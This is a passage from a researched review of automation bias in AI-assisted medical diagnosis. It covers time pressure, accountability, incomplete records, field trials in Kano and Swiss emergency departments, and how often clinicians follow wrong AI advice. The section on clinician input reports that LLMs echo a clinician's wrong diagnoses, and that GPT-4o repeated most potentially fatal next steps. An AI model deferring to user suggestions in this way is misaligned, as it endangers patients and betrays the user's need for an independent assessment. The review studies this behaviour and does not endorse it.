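*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) used the same experiment to study a different error, in which a wrong AI estimate seems to confirm an expert's similar wrong estimate. The countdown appeared to weaken this effect, even though it increased overall reliance on the AI.

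A countdown is also a crude imitation of the pressure in a busy laboratory, which comes from the number of cases. In earlier research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions*, people under time limits relied more on automation in some experiments and less in others.

### Does a heavier workload stop people checking?

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, 6 of them in health care, and found automation bias even when people were doing a single task, typically a diagnostic one in which the advice was hard to verify. Researchers had previously thought that the bias occurs only when people are doing several things at once. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that people become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. The 2017 review links automation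 bias to cognitive load, the mental effort that a decision takes. A vignette can therefore produce the bias without the distractions of a ward, because checking a diagnosis takes effort in both settings. However, few of the studies tested the bias statistically against a control condition.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) varied the workload in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine written cases. Each case came with a list of drugs, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The software flagged the dangerous drug in three cases, missed it and flagged a safe one in another three, and was switched off in the rest. Some lists had three drugs and others had eight, and in some of the three-drug cases the students had to stop and calculate a dose.

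| Workload | Missed the dangerous drug, no software | Missed it, wrong software | Left out the safe drug, wrong software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three drugs | 45.8% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Three drugs and an interruption | 54.8% | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Eight drugs | 48.3% | 75.0% | 64.2% |

Students did much worse when the software was wrong, at every level of workload, but neither the longer lists nor the interruptions significantly increased the harm. Students followed fewer false alerts when they were interrupted (p = 0.08), which was the difference closest to significance and is contrary to the common claim.

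*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) also reports how much time the same students spent checking a drug reference built into the system. Among cases in which a student opened the reference, students spent 34% of their time reading it when the software was off, 18% when its alerts were correct and 27% when they were wrong. The share also fell from 34% when the list had three drugs to 20% when it had eight. Students who followed a false alert had spent 24% of their time on the reference, compared with 30% for those who resisted it.

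These results give some support to the worry about time pressure, because less checking was associated with more errors. But checking often didn't prevent errors. Of the students who opened the reference entry that contradicted a false alert, 46% followed the alert anyway. Even if a deadline stopped everyone from checking, and everyone who didn't check followed the alert, that rate could only slightly more than double, from 46% to 100%. An earlier analysis of the experiment also complicates the theory about cognitive load, because students who missed dangerous drugs had experienced less load than those who caught them. They may have found the task easier because they weren't checking.

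The students had no deadline and were prescribing, not diagnosing. Practising doctors might check more efficiently or take more shortcuts.

### Hurried doctors make more mistakes of their own

Time pressure can make diagnoses less accurate even when no AI is involved. In *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?* (2016), Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues gave eight written cases to 42 senior residents in Saudi Arabia. After each case, they told one group that it was behind schedule. Those residents spent 96 seconds on a case, compared with 152 in the other group, and their average accuracy score was 0.33, compared with 0.51. In later analyses, the loss appeared only when the cases were not too difficult and the doctors had an intermediate level of expertise. Other experiments with residents have found smaller losses or none, so a drop of 0.18 is probably near the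 top of the range.

In the chain from suggestion to injury, this loss lowers d, the chance that the clinician would have been right without the software's suggestion, so the software has fewer right answers to overturn. Time pressure can therefore reduce how many errors the software causes while increasing how many patients get a wrong diagnosis.

Time pressure might also raise the switching rate. *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure* (ALQahtani, Rotgans and Mamede, 2018) found that residents under pressure felt more stress and thought of fewer possible diagnoses. A doctor would then have fewer alternatives to weigh against a wrong suggestion. Neither experiment included advice, so this is a guess.

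### Advice that nobody reads

In most vignette experiments, the advice is already on the screen. In a clinic, somebody may have to open a program, type in the findings and read the answer, and a clinician with a full waiting room may not bother. Time pressure can therefore lower u, the chance that the clinician reads the suggestion. Even with 75 minutes for six cases, only about 70% of the physicians in Qazi's trial consulted ChatGPT. An experiment that displays the suggestion automatically can't detect a drop in u. It can detect only the opposite effect, in which hurried clinicians read the advice and check it less.

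There is little evidence from working clinics, and much of it concerns prescribing alerts. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* cites evidence that clinicians frequently override such alerts. In *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, users of a live system complained that excessive alerts distracted them but also worried about relying on the system too much. A count of overrides does not show whether clinicians read the alerts and rejected them, which is evidence about s, or dismissed them unread, which is evidence about u.

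The most useful figure for diagnosis comes from software that interprets ECGs. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of tracings that such software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. If both percentages are shares of all the wrong labels, about two in five accepted labels led to unnecessary treatment.

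Some of those clinicians would have misread the tracing without the software, so wrong switches can't account for more than the whole quarter:

u × d × s ≤ 0.25

In the dermatology study with natural errors, where every physician saw the LLM's answer, about 18.5% of wrong suggestions led the physician to switch to a wrong answer. That rate is compatible with the ECG figure, but the tasks are very different, and the true ECG rate could be far below the upper limit.

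No study seems to have measured how u changes as a clinic gets busier, but an example shows how much it could matter. The illustrative clinic had u = 0.7, e = 0.08, d = 0.8 and s = 0.25, which produced 11 wrong switches per 1,000 patients. Suppose that on a busy day clinicians read only 40% of the suggestions (u = 0.4), would be right unaided in 60% of cases (d = 0.6), and switch 35% of the time when they are right and the suggestion is wrong (s = 0.35). Wrong switches then fall to 7 per 1,000, even though the clinicians are more suggestible. The switching rate would have to reach 58% to keep the number at 11.

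Patients are still much worse off. If correct suggestions fix a quarter of the clinicians' own errors, as before, total wrong diagnoses rise from 179 to 370 per 1,000. The whole increase comes from the clinicians' own mistakes, since the software causes fewer errors than before.

The effect on u depends on how the software is set up. If its answer appears at the top of the record before the clinician has started thinking, reading it is quicker than working the case out, so hurried clinicians may read more of the advice. An organisation can also require clinicians to use the software, as a Swiss trial in emergency departments did.

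### Answering for a mistake

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, measures how readily people obey a computer when little depends on it. Students in a flight simulation had a monitoring aid whose instructions were right 94% of the time, and they knew that the gauges were always right. On average, they still obeyed 3.9 of the 6 instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and 23% of them obeyed all 6. Their average estimate of the aid's accuracy was 82%, so they didn't think it was infallible.

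In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants showed less automation bias when made accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A clinic that holds its staff accountable mainly for how many patients they see shouldn't expect the same benefit.

The results for professionals are less clear. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but that comparison was post hoc, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully. If professionals already feel responsible, making them accountable in an experiment will change little, and the lack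 of consequences in a vignette may distort clinicians' answers less than students'.

Two experiments from outside medicine also gave conflicting results on the effect of responsibility. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. They made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but accountability removed the difference. In *Check the box!*, a study of hiring decisions with AI, people told that they were responsible for the decision spent 207 seconds on the main level of applicant information in the first task, compared with 234 seconds for the control group.

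Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, came closest to the clinical question. They analysed the answers of 96 licensed physicians to ten vignettes adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination. The physicians gave a diagnosis, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could revise their own if the two differed. Liu and Wu randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read that responsibility lay fully with the physician, and another that physician and AI shared it equally. A third received reminders of their responsibility when they and the AI disagreed, and the control group read nothing about responsibility.

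| Group | Final accuracy | Difference from control in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.4 (−8.9 to 9.8) |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to 0.7) |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | 12.5 (4.3 to 20.7) |

Giving physicians full responsibility, which is closest to a clinician's usual legal position, made no detectable difference, but with 24 physicians in each group, the trial could have missed a change of several points in either direction. The groups were about equally accurate before they saw the AI's diagnosis. The equal-responsibility and reminder groups both revised their answers more than the control group did, which went with better answers in one group and possibly worse answers in the other.

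The reminder may have worked by making physicians reread the case rather than by making them feel responsible. The trial can't separate these explanations because no group got a neutral prompt to check the case. Final accuracy combines resisting wrong advice with accepting right advice, and Liu and Wu don't report the two separately, so their trial gives no switching rate. The responsibility was also only a statement on a screen, because physicians can't be sued over a vignette.

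### Blame, lawsuits and payment

Real liability might have a stronger effect, but it wouldn't always make clinicians more independent. Liu and Wu note that current arrangements often place most of the burden on the individual clinician, which may lead clinicians to protect themselves by either ignoring the AI or following it.

When a physician disagrees with a suggestion and can't settle the matter, following it may shift some of the blame for an error to the software or to the hospital that bought it. If the physician overrides a suggestion that was right, the record contains a correct warning that the physician dismissed. Fear of leaving that record pushes the physician towards the software's answer, which raises s. Fear of following wrong advice could lead the physician to reject the advice or stop opening the program, which lowers s or u.

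The type of error probably matters too. Ordering a test after a false alarm is easier to defend than sending a patient home after false reassurance, so liability may make clinicians more willing to accept a false alarm and less willing to accept an all-clear.

People may also feel less responsible for a decision when software contributed to it. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that AI input reduced users' sense of responsibility for racial bias in decisions. Those decisions were not clinical, and feeling less responsible doesn't necessarily mean checking the software's advice less.

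Evidence on whether higher stakes or better pay change how clinicians use advice is hard to find. Lyell and colleagues gave their students two cinema vouchers and a certificate for taking part, whatever they prescribed. They also told the students to take as much care as they would with a real patient, but the students still followed almost two thirds of the false alerts. Asking people to imagine consequences is evidently not enough to prevent automation bias. The radiologists in Gur's study read mammograms better in the clinic than in the laboratory, but the stakes were not the only difference between the two settings.

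### How large are the effects?

The countdown in the pathology experiment raised reliance by about an eighth. If the switching rate rose in the same proportion, from 25% to 28%, the illustrative clinic would have about 13 wrong switches per 1,000 patients instead of 11. A fall in u from 0.7 to 0.6 would be enough to cancel that increase. The evidence supports a small increase in reliance when hurried clinicians see the advice, but not the claim that busy clinics must have more wrong switches. Time pressure can have a much larger effect on unaided accuracy, and that loss would harm patients even in a clinic with no AI.

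Accountability reduced automation bias in some experiments with students, but telling physicians that they were fully responsible changed their accuracy by less than half a point, with a wide margin of error. A well-timed reminder had a much larger effect, but the evidence for it is weak because it comes from one trial with 24 physicians per group. Real liability could make clinicians more or less likely to follow wrong advice. This evidence doesn't justify a large correction, up or down, to the switching rate that a vignette experiment measures.

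## What changes when the patient is present and information keeps arriving?

Much of the diagnostic work is done before a vignette begins. Somebody has chosen the relevant facts, put them into medical language and arranged them in a sensible order. A real patient may mention the most important symptom last, or not at all if nobody asks. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* points out that the written cases used to test LLMs supply all the necessary information at the start. In practice, clinicians gather it in steps from several sources and keep re-evaluating it.

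Diagnostic AI in a clinic usually relies on what the clinician has found out and entered, so if nobody asks an important question, the AI's suggestion and the clinician's own judgment can both be wrong. New information that keeps arriving after the suggestion may show that it was wrong, or the clinician may interpret the information to fit the suggestion.

### What the software gets to see

Kostopoulou, Tracey and Delaney (2021), in *Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?*, measured how much of a patient's story reaches the record. They analysed the notes of 34 British general practitioners (GPs) who had each seen 12 actors playing patients. Each actor's script contained 34 to 56 facts that a GP could ask about. With their ordinary record system, the GPs recorded about 12 items per visit, 71% of them related to the diagnosis they eventually gave.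 With a system that suggested diagnoses and made symptoms easier to enter, they recorded about 16 items, 63% of them related to their diagnosis.

Kostopoulou and colleagues see the 71% as a sign of bias, because doctors who write their notes after a visit tend to remember and record what supports their conclusion. Some of it surely isn't bias, since a doctor who finds several signs of asthma will both write them down and diagnose asthma. The lower share with the tool suggests that the GPs had been leaving out other findings, but the tool also listed symptoms of other diseases for them to tick, which would lower the share by itself. Either way, the notes probably fitted the diagnosis better than the patient's actual symptoms did.

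Notes of real visits have gaps too. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared recordings of 49 visits to US veterans' clinics with the clinicians' notes. Only 31 notes accurately reflected the issues patients raised, and 21 accurately reflected those clinicians raised. One study in *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* checked records against direct observation and found that the typical clinical action was recorded 60% of the time. Another study used audio recordings and found 83%. In both studies, the figure varied widely from one action to another.

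Software that works from the same information as the clinician may make the same mistakes. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by an LLM. A separate AI assistant listened to the conversation and had no other information about the case. It produced suggestions in every consultation, but doctors saw them in only 140, chosen at random. (One of the study's three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.)

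The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of those 140 consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of them (57%). Some of those doctors would probably have made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion, because in the 120 consultations where suggestions were hidden, the assistant was wrong 47 times and the doctor made the same mistake in 19 of those cases (40%). After statistical adjustment, showing the wrong suggestion raised the rate of matching diagnoses by 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to 37).

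Roughly 70% of the cases in which doctors appeared to follow a wrong AI suggestion might therefore have happened anyway. The remaining 17 points are close to the result of the dermatology study, in which 18.5% of wrong suggestions led doctors to switch to a wrong diagnosis. But the interval is wide, and some of these doctors would otherwise have given a different wrong diagnosis. Missing information may not be the only reason doctors and the AI made the same mistakes, because the researchers had picked difficult cases, which both tend to get wrong.

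A seeded error is not necessarily one the clinician was likely to make alone. When the clinician and the software make the same mistakes, for whatever reason, d is lower and the clinician has fewer right answers for the software to overturn. The software is also less useful as a second opinion, because it tends to be wrong when the clinician is.

Even so, the assistant helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and they included the right one in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it. The gain came from the harder cases. In the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant. The real harm is probably smaller, because the researchers defined a case as easy if the unassisted doctors in the same study had done well on it.

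### Telling the software what you think

Clinicians can also influence an LLM by telling it what they suspect. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight models. Each model first analysed the case without clinician input. It then received the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and was told to do its own analysis.

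When the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it in their own lists 20.4 percentage points more often than when they worked alone. Part of that gain may be copying. When the clinician's list omitted the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model that many vignette experiments used, whereas Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

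The misleading lists also contained next steps that could harm the patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that expert raters had judged potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro, set to reason at length, repeated 11%. Lopez and colleagues tested remedies on three models and could recover the accuracy lost to misleading input, in particular by telling the models that the clinician was unsure.

A clinician who types a wrong idea into a diagnostic AI and gets it back may mistake the reply for independent confirmation. Most vignette experiments can't detect this, because the researchers prepare the AI's suggestions before any participant has said anything about the case.

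### Two clinics in Kano

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM on notes that health workers wrote about real patients, then had a physician examine the same patients. The study covered 660 visits to 21 community health workers at two private outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. Community health workers have a three-year diploma and often treat patients in places with no doctor.

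The health worker questioned and examined the patient, then wrote a note with a diagnosis, any tests and a treatment plan. An LLM commented on the note, and the health worker wrote a revised plan. The patient then saw a physician, who started afresh, ordered tests and provided the actual treatment. Usually that evening or the next day, the physician rated the health worker's two plans without being told which was which.

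Because of a fault in the record system, physicians initially always saw the unassisted plan first. The blinded comparison therefore uses only the 491 visits after the researchers fixed the fault.

The LLM had a large effect on what health workers wrote. They changed prescriptions in 54% of notes, diagnoses in 41% and tests in 33%. In 95% of encounters, they said the feedback helped them provide better care, and in only 0.5% did they report an LLM error. They had to document any error they reported, which may have discouraged reporting. In a survey at the end, 10 of 18 agreed that the LLM's feedback had contained errors.

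The physicians who had examined the patients saw little difference between the two plans:

| Physician's judgement | Unassisted plans | Change with LLM (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 64.2% | −0.9 |
| Missing diagnosis | 42.6% | 0.0 |
| Incorrect or unnecessary diagnosis | 18.6% | +0.2 |
| Missing medication | 38.3% | −2.5 |
| Incorrect or unnecessary medication | 20.8% | +0.4 |
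| Missing care instructions | 41.1% | −2.2 |
| Could cause short-term harm | 52.4% | −1.8 |
| Risk of long-term harm | 8.6% | −0.9 |

Only the reductions in missing medication and missing care instructions were statistically significant. For plans with any error, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points fewer to 2 points more, so the study rules out a large improvement by this measure. Physicians rated the two plans as equally harmful for 51% of patients, and their preferences were almost evenly split for the rest.

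Abaluck and colleagues also offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, which provided a standard independent of anyone's opinion. After the LLM's feedback, health workers dropped 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, with one positive result in each group. The feedback did not significantly reduce the number of patients whose condition went untested or the number who would have received the wrong treatment.

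In the one case where a positive malaria test disappeared, the health worker had misapplied good advice. The LLM had said to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test and left the malaria drug in the plan. The chain from suggestion to injury does not account for this kind of mistake, because the suggestion was right.

### Did the health workers pick the better advice?

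The LLM recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify whether each change would bring the plan closer to the physician's. About 53% would have done so, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear.

Health workers followed 34% of all the recommendations. Based on the study's counts, they followed 37% of those that would have moved the plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. They were more selective about prescriptions, following 52% of the changes toward the physician's plan and 35% of the changes away from it. For laboratory tests, the figures were 48% and 45%, so they barely distinguished between the two.

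The study's nearest equivalent to a switching rate is how often the health workers accepted unhelpful recommendations. This rate is almost the same as the 35% in the dermatology study, which tested physicians with written questions. The similarity may be a coincidence, since adding an unnecessary blood test is a much smaller mistake than abandoning a correct diagnosis. But it gives some reason to think that people accept bad advice about as readily after meeting a patient as they do when answering questions on a screen.

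Poor notes explain only part of the bad advice. The researchers replaced the health worker's description of each patient with the physician's and ran the LLM again. Its recommendations on tests moved closer to the physician's decisions, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from those decisions. The new notes kept the health worker's diagnosis and plan, which could still have steered the LLM in the way Lopez and colleagues describe.

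### Why the notes looked better than the care

Three academic physicians in Kano reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients, with two reviewers assessing each patient's plans. The researchers had selected patients whose unassisted plan looked especially harmful or whose two plans the on-site physician had rated very differently. The reviewers found errors in 63% of the unassisted plans and 16 percentage points fewer in the assisted ones. For the same patients, the on-site physicians found errors in 93% of the unassisted plans and only 4 percentage points fewer in the assisted ones.

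A reviewer who has only a note can check whether the plan fits the recorded facts. An LLM that reads the same note can improve that fit, for example by recommending treatment for a high blood pressure reading that the health worker recorded but ignored. The note doesn't show either of them whether the health worker forgot to ask about something, or whether the patient is likely to take another daily tablet. An LLM can therefore get higher ratings from note-based reviews by making a plan more complete on paper. Raters in a large trial in Kenyan clinics also worked from written records.

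In Kano, however, the reviewers had more than the health worker's notes. They also read the on-site physician's note and the test results, so missing information can't explain the whole disagreement. Most of it seems to have concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the reviewers valued the extra care recommended by the LLM more than the on-site physicians did. The reviewers, who had more training, may have been right about the long-term risks, and the on-site physicians may have been right that the treatment wouldn't work for these patients or wasn't what they had come for. The study has no data on later health outcomes that could settle the disagreement.

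The sample was also small. The two groups' estimates differ by 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 25 by a rough calculation. The on-site ratings of the larger sample are stronger evidence that the LLM helped little.

The study has other limits. The health workers treated nobody, knew they were under scrutiny, and faced no pressure from patients or the clinic's finances. The on-site physicians knew things the health workers hadn't found out, which inflates the 64% error rate, although it affects both plans equally. In 77% of visits, the health worker would normally have referred the patient to a physician. An LLM that adds little to a health worker's plan might add more or less to a doctor's.

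### The same idea on a screen and with actors

The tool that increased the GPs' note-taking came from a series of experiments on giving doctors a list of possible diagnoses before they start asking questions. Doctors form their first ideas within seconds, and these ideas influence what they ask next, so the list should work best at the beginning.

The research group first tested this in 2015, when 297 GPs in England diagnosed nine computer-simulated patients. The GPs read a short introduction, then asked a researcher for more information by phone, and the researcher put the answers on their screens. Unaided GPs diagnosed 63% of cases correctly. GPs who saw the list before asking anything got 69% right (odds ratio 1.31, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). GPs who saw the list only after giving a first diagnosis got 65% right, which was not significantly better than unaided GPs.

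In 2017, the group built the early list into a working record system and tested it with 34 GPs, who saw actors in a simulated surgery with ten-minute appointments. Each GP saw six patients without the tool on one day and six others with it on another. Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58% with the tool (odds ratio 1.41, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.77), and the consultations did not take significantly longer.

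The tool therefore still helped when actors replaced the on-screen patients. The benefit may have grown from 6 points to 8 or 9, but the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely. GPs made a smaller proportion of correct diagnoses with the actors, which fits the earlier argument that a tool's effect on accuracy can carry over between settings even when accuracy itself doesn't. But the researchers changed more than the realism between the two experiments. The second tool rearranged its list as GPs entered symptoms, and some of the cases were different. GPs always used the tool on the second day, but they didn't improve during either session, so practice probably doesn't explain the gain. They also knew that the patients were actors, and nobody interrupted them.

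Neither experiment can show whether the effect of wrong advice carries over in the same way. In the first, the list averaged 17 diagnoses and always included the right one. The GPs who saw the list late had already given a diagnosis, so the researchers could have counted how often they switched to a wrong diagnosis, but they reported only accuracy.

If a good suggestion has more influence before the doctor has formed an opinion, a bad one probably does too. That would fit the experiment about injured children, where the wrong recommendations came late and few clinicians switched. But no study in this series compared GPs given a wrong suggestion early with GPs given the same suggestion late.

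### Reading new findings in the light of a suggestion

Later work by the same group revealed cases in stages to see whether an early list of suggested diagnoses affects how doctors interpret new information. In one experiment from *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022), 248 GPs each read the beginning of two cases and gave a first diagnosis for each. In the second case, they saw a list of 12 suggestions after giving that diagnosis. In both cases, they could then ask for up to seven further findings, which the researchers had designed to be neutral, and rated how strongly each finding supported their diagnosis.

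GPs who had seen the list rated the neutral findings as slightly more supportive of their own diagnosis, by 0.37 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers had expected the list to make GPs more open-minded, but the GPs' first diagnosis was usually on it, so they may have taken the list as confirmation.

In a further experiment, Kourtidis and colleagues showed a new group of GPs the same list without the most likely diagnosis. Among GPs who had started with that diagnosis, 18.9% changed it, compared with 9.4% of those who had seen it on the list and 18.0% of those who had seen no list. Seeing their own diagnosis on the list seems to have halved the share of GPs who changed their minds, while a list of only alternatives had almost no effect.

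These changes of diagnosis are not wrong switches. The later findings were neutral, so a GP who kept the first diagnosis was behaving reasonably. The two lists also went to separate groups of GPs recruited at different times, and GPs' initial confidence affected their behaviour much more consistently than the list did. Still, the result points to a kind of harm that a count of wrong switches leaves out. Suppose 100 clinicians start with a wrong diagnosis and later findings would lead 18 of them to correct it. If the software agrees with the wrong diagnosis and only 9 correct it, the software has caused 9 wrong final diagnoses.

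A trial that compares final diagnoses with and without AI would count those 9 errors, but an experiment that records answers only immediately before and after the AI's suggestion would miss them, even if its participants behaved exactly as they do in clinics.

### When the treatment results contradict the software

Treatment results are another source of new information, and one of the ways in which doctors catch a wrong diagnosis.

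In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn from treatment results when an AI has given them the wrong expectation. In their first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the labels did not predict how well the drug worked.

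The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for those labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

Because participants followed the label, they left only about 3 of the 30 highly sensitive patients untreated on average, which gave them little evidence of how such patients did without the drug. Their rating of 69.5 almost matches the recovery rate among treated patients, as it might if they never compared treated patients with untreated ones. They left about 13 of the less sensitive patients untreated, and their rating for that group was nearly perfect.

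In the second experiment, 118 other physicians tested a drug that did nothing. Among both highly sensitive and less sensitive patients, 70% recovered with or without it. The physicians left about 19 of the 30 less sensitive patients untreated, which was enough to see that these patients recovered just as often without the drug. They still rated its effectiveness at 47 for those patients and 68 for the highly sensitive ones, when the correct answer was 0, so lack of evidence can't explain their error.

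The experiments show that physicians can fail to notice a false label even when they get immediate and unambiguous feedback. Feedback on a ward is usually slower and harder to interpret, because patients differ in many ways and often recover whatever the doctor does. But a ward doctor can also draw on the patient's history, an examination and knowledge of the disease. The physicians in the experiments had only the label and the result, and no obvious reason to suspect the label. They were also choosing a treatment, not making a diagnosis. Vinas and colleagues did not include a group that received labels from a human expert, so the physicians might have trusted any confident classification equally.

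### At a simulated bedside

Physicians did better at rejecting bad advice in a more realistic experiment, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In a room fitted out as an intensive care unit, 38 physicians assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient was a mannequin with a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw a recommendation presented as an AI's, and could then change their doses. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous.

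Physicians were asked whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it. They said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations, or 92% counting physicians who asked for a senior opinion, and 29% of the safe ones. When the nurse argued for the dangerous dose, physicians gave in only 5% of the time.

The physicians had examined the patient and committed to a dose before they saw the AI's recommendation, which probably helped them reject the dangerous ones. But Festor and colleagues had made the dangerous doses extreme, and had told the physicians that nobody had yet tested the AI on patients in real time. A plausible wrong diagnosis from an established tool would be harder to reject. The AI's dose may also still have influenced physicians who stopped it. The researchers measured how far physicians moved their own doses towards the AI's, and found no significant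 difference between safe and dangerous recommendations.

Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half of the physicians, showed that they looked more often at the AI's screen when its recommendation was dangerous, but no more often at the monitor or the chart. They seem to have judged the advice against what they already knew about the patient. That is enough to reject an absurd dose, but it would not help a clinician whose first assessment had missed the finding that would prove the software wrong, even if that finding was still on the monitor.

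## What have trials in real clinics found?

In nearly all the studies described so far, wrong advice could not affect anyone's treatment. A field trial compares real patients whose clinicians have a tool with those whose clinicians don't, so it can detect harm as well as benefit. Some field trials record only process measures, which rate what the clinician did or wrote. Others record patient outcomes, meaning what happened to the patient afterwards.

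Trials in real clinics are rare. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of LLMs in clinical medicine from January 2022 to September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those (0.4% of all the studies) were prospective randomised trials. These counts cover every clinical use of LLMs, not only diagnosis.

### A diagnosis program in four emergency departments

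The trial most directly comparable to vignette experiments tested Isabel Pro, an older program that had done well in them. The program takes a patient's age, sex and symptoms and lists diseases that could explain the symptoms. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, DDX-BRO, which ran in four Swiss emergency departments. Each department went through six alternating periods with and without the program, and a random draw decided which came first.

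The 1,204 patients had abdominal pain, fever of unknown origin, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness. Hautz's team chose these complaints because they have many possible causes, which should give a list of suggestions its best chance to help. A nurse entered each patient's main symptom, and the resident doctor added other findings after the history and examination. Nurses reminded residents to use the program, and residents skipped it for 40 of 559 patients. In the chain from suggestion to injury, u (the chance that the clinician reads the suggestion) was therefore at most about 0.93.

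The main outcome was whether a patient had any of several warning signs of a poor first diagnosis. Patients met this outcome if they died, sought unscheduled care or turned out to have a different diagnosis within 14 days, or if they moved unexpectedly from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours. The program made no detectable difference to this outcome.

| Outcome | With Isabel Pro | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
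|---|---|---|---|
| Any warning sign | 18% | 18% | 0.96 (0.71 to 1.30) |
| Different diagnosis at follow-up | 7% | 9% | 0.73 (0.47 to 1.13) |
| Unscheduled care within 3 days | 5% | 4% | 1.23 (0.72 to 2.09) |
| Unscheduled care within 7 days | 10% | 7% | 1.60 (1.05 to 2.45) |
| Unscheduled care within 14 days | 12% | 11% | 1.21 (0.84 to 1.74) |

Only the 7-day result suggests harm. It is one of 15 secondary comparisons with a reported p-value, and with that many, one significant result by chance would not be surprising. Most of the gap closed in the following week, when another 26 patients sought care in the group without the program and another 12 in the group with it. The 7-day result is therefore weak evidence of injury, though a future trial should look at early returns again.

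Serious adverse events affected 9% of patients with the program and 8% without. Investigators at the hospitals attributed none of them to the program, but it is hard to tell whether a list of diseases contributed to harm, because a doctor who pursued the wrong disease may not remember where the idea came from.

The warning signs are also an imprecise measure of diagnostic error. Hautz's team had consultants review the records of 100 patients, half of whom had a warning sign. The consultants found a missed opportunity to make the diagnosis in 54% of patients with a sign and 4% of those without. So nearly half of the patients with a sign had probably received a reasonable diagnosis, and counting them as possible failures makes it harder to detect a change in the number of real errors.

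### Why the vignettes promised more

A 2016 meta-analysis by Riches and colleagues found that Isabel Pro's suggestions included the right diagnosis 89% of the time, the best result of any program it covered. It also pooled six studies that compared doctors' diagnoses before and after they consulted such programs, and found a small improvement. Hautz's team used those six studies to plan the trial, and expected the program to lower the rate of warning signs by 5 percentage points. Converted into percentage points, the trial's confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 4.6 to an increase of about 4.3, which just excludes the expected drop.

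Sibbald and colleagues (2022) tested the same program on 190 medical students, residents and practising physicians, who each diagnosed 16 vignettes. Participants who used it early added an average of 2.3 diagnoses to their lists, and those who used it late added 0.9. The right diagnosis appeared on the list 7% more often with early use and 8% more often with late use.

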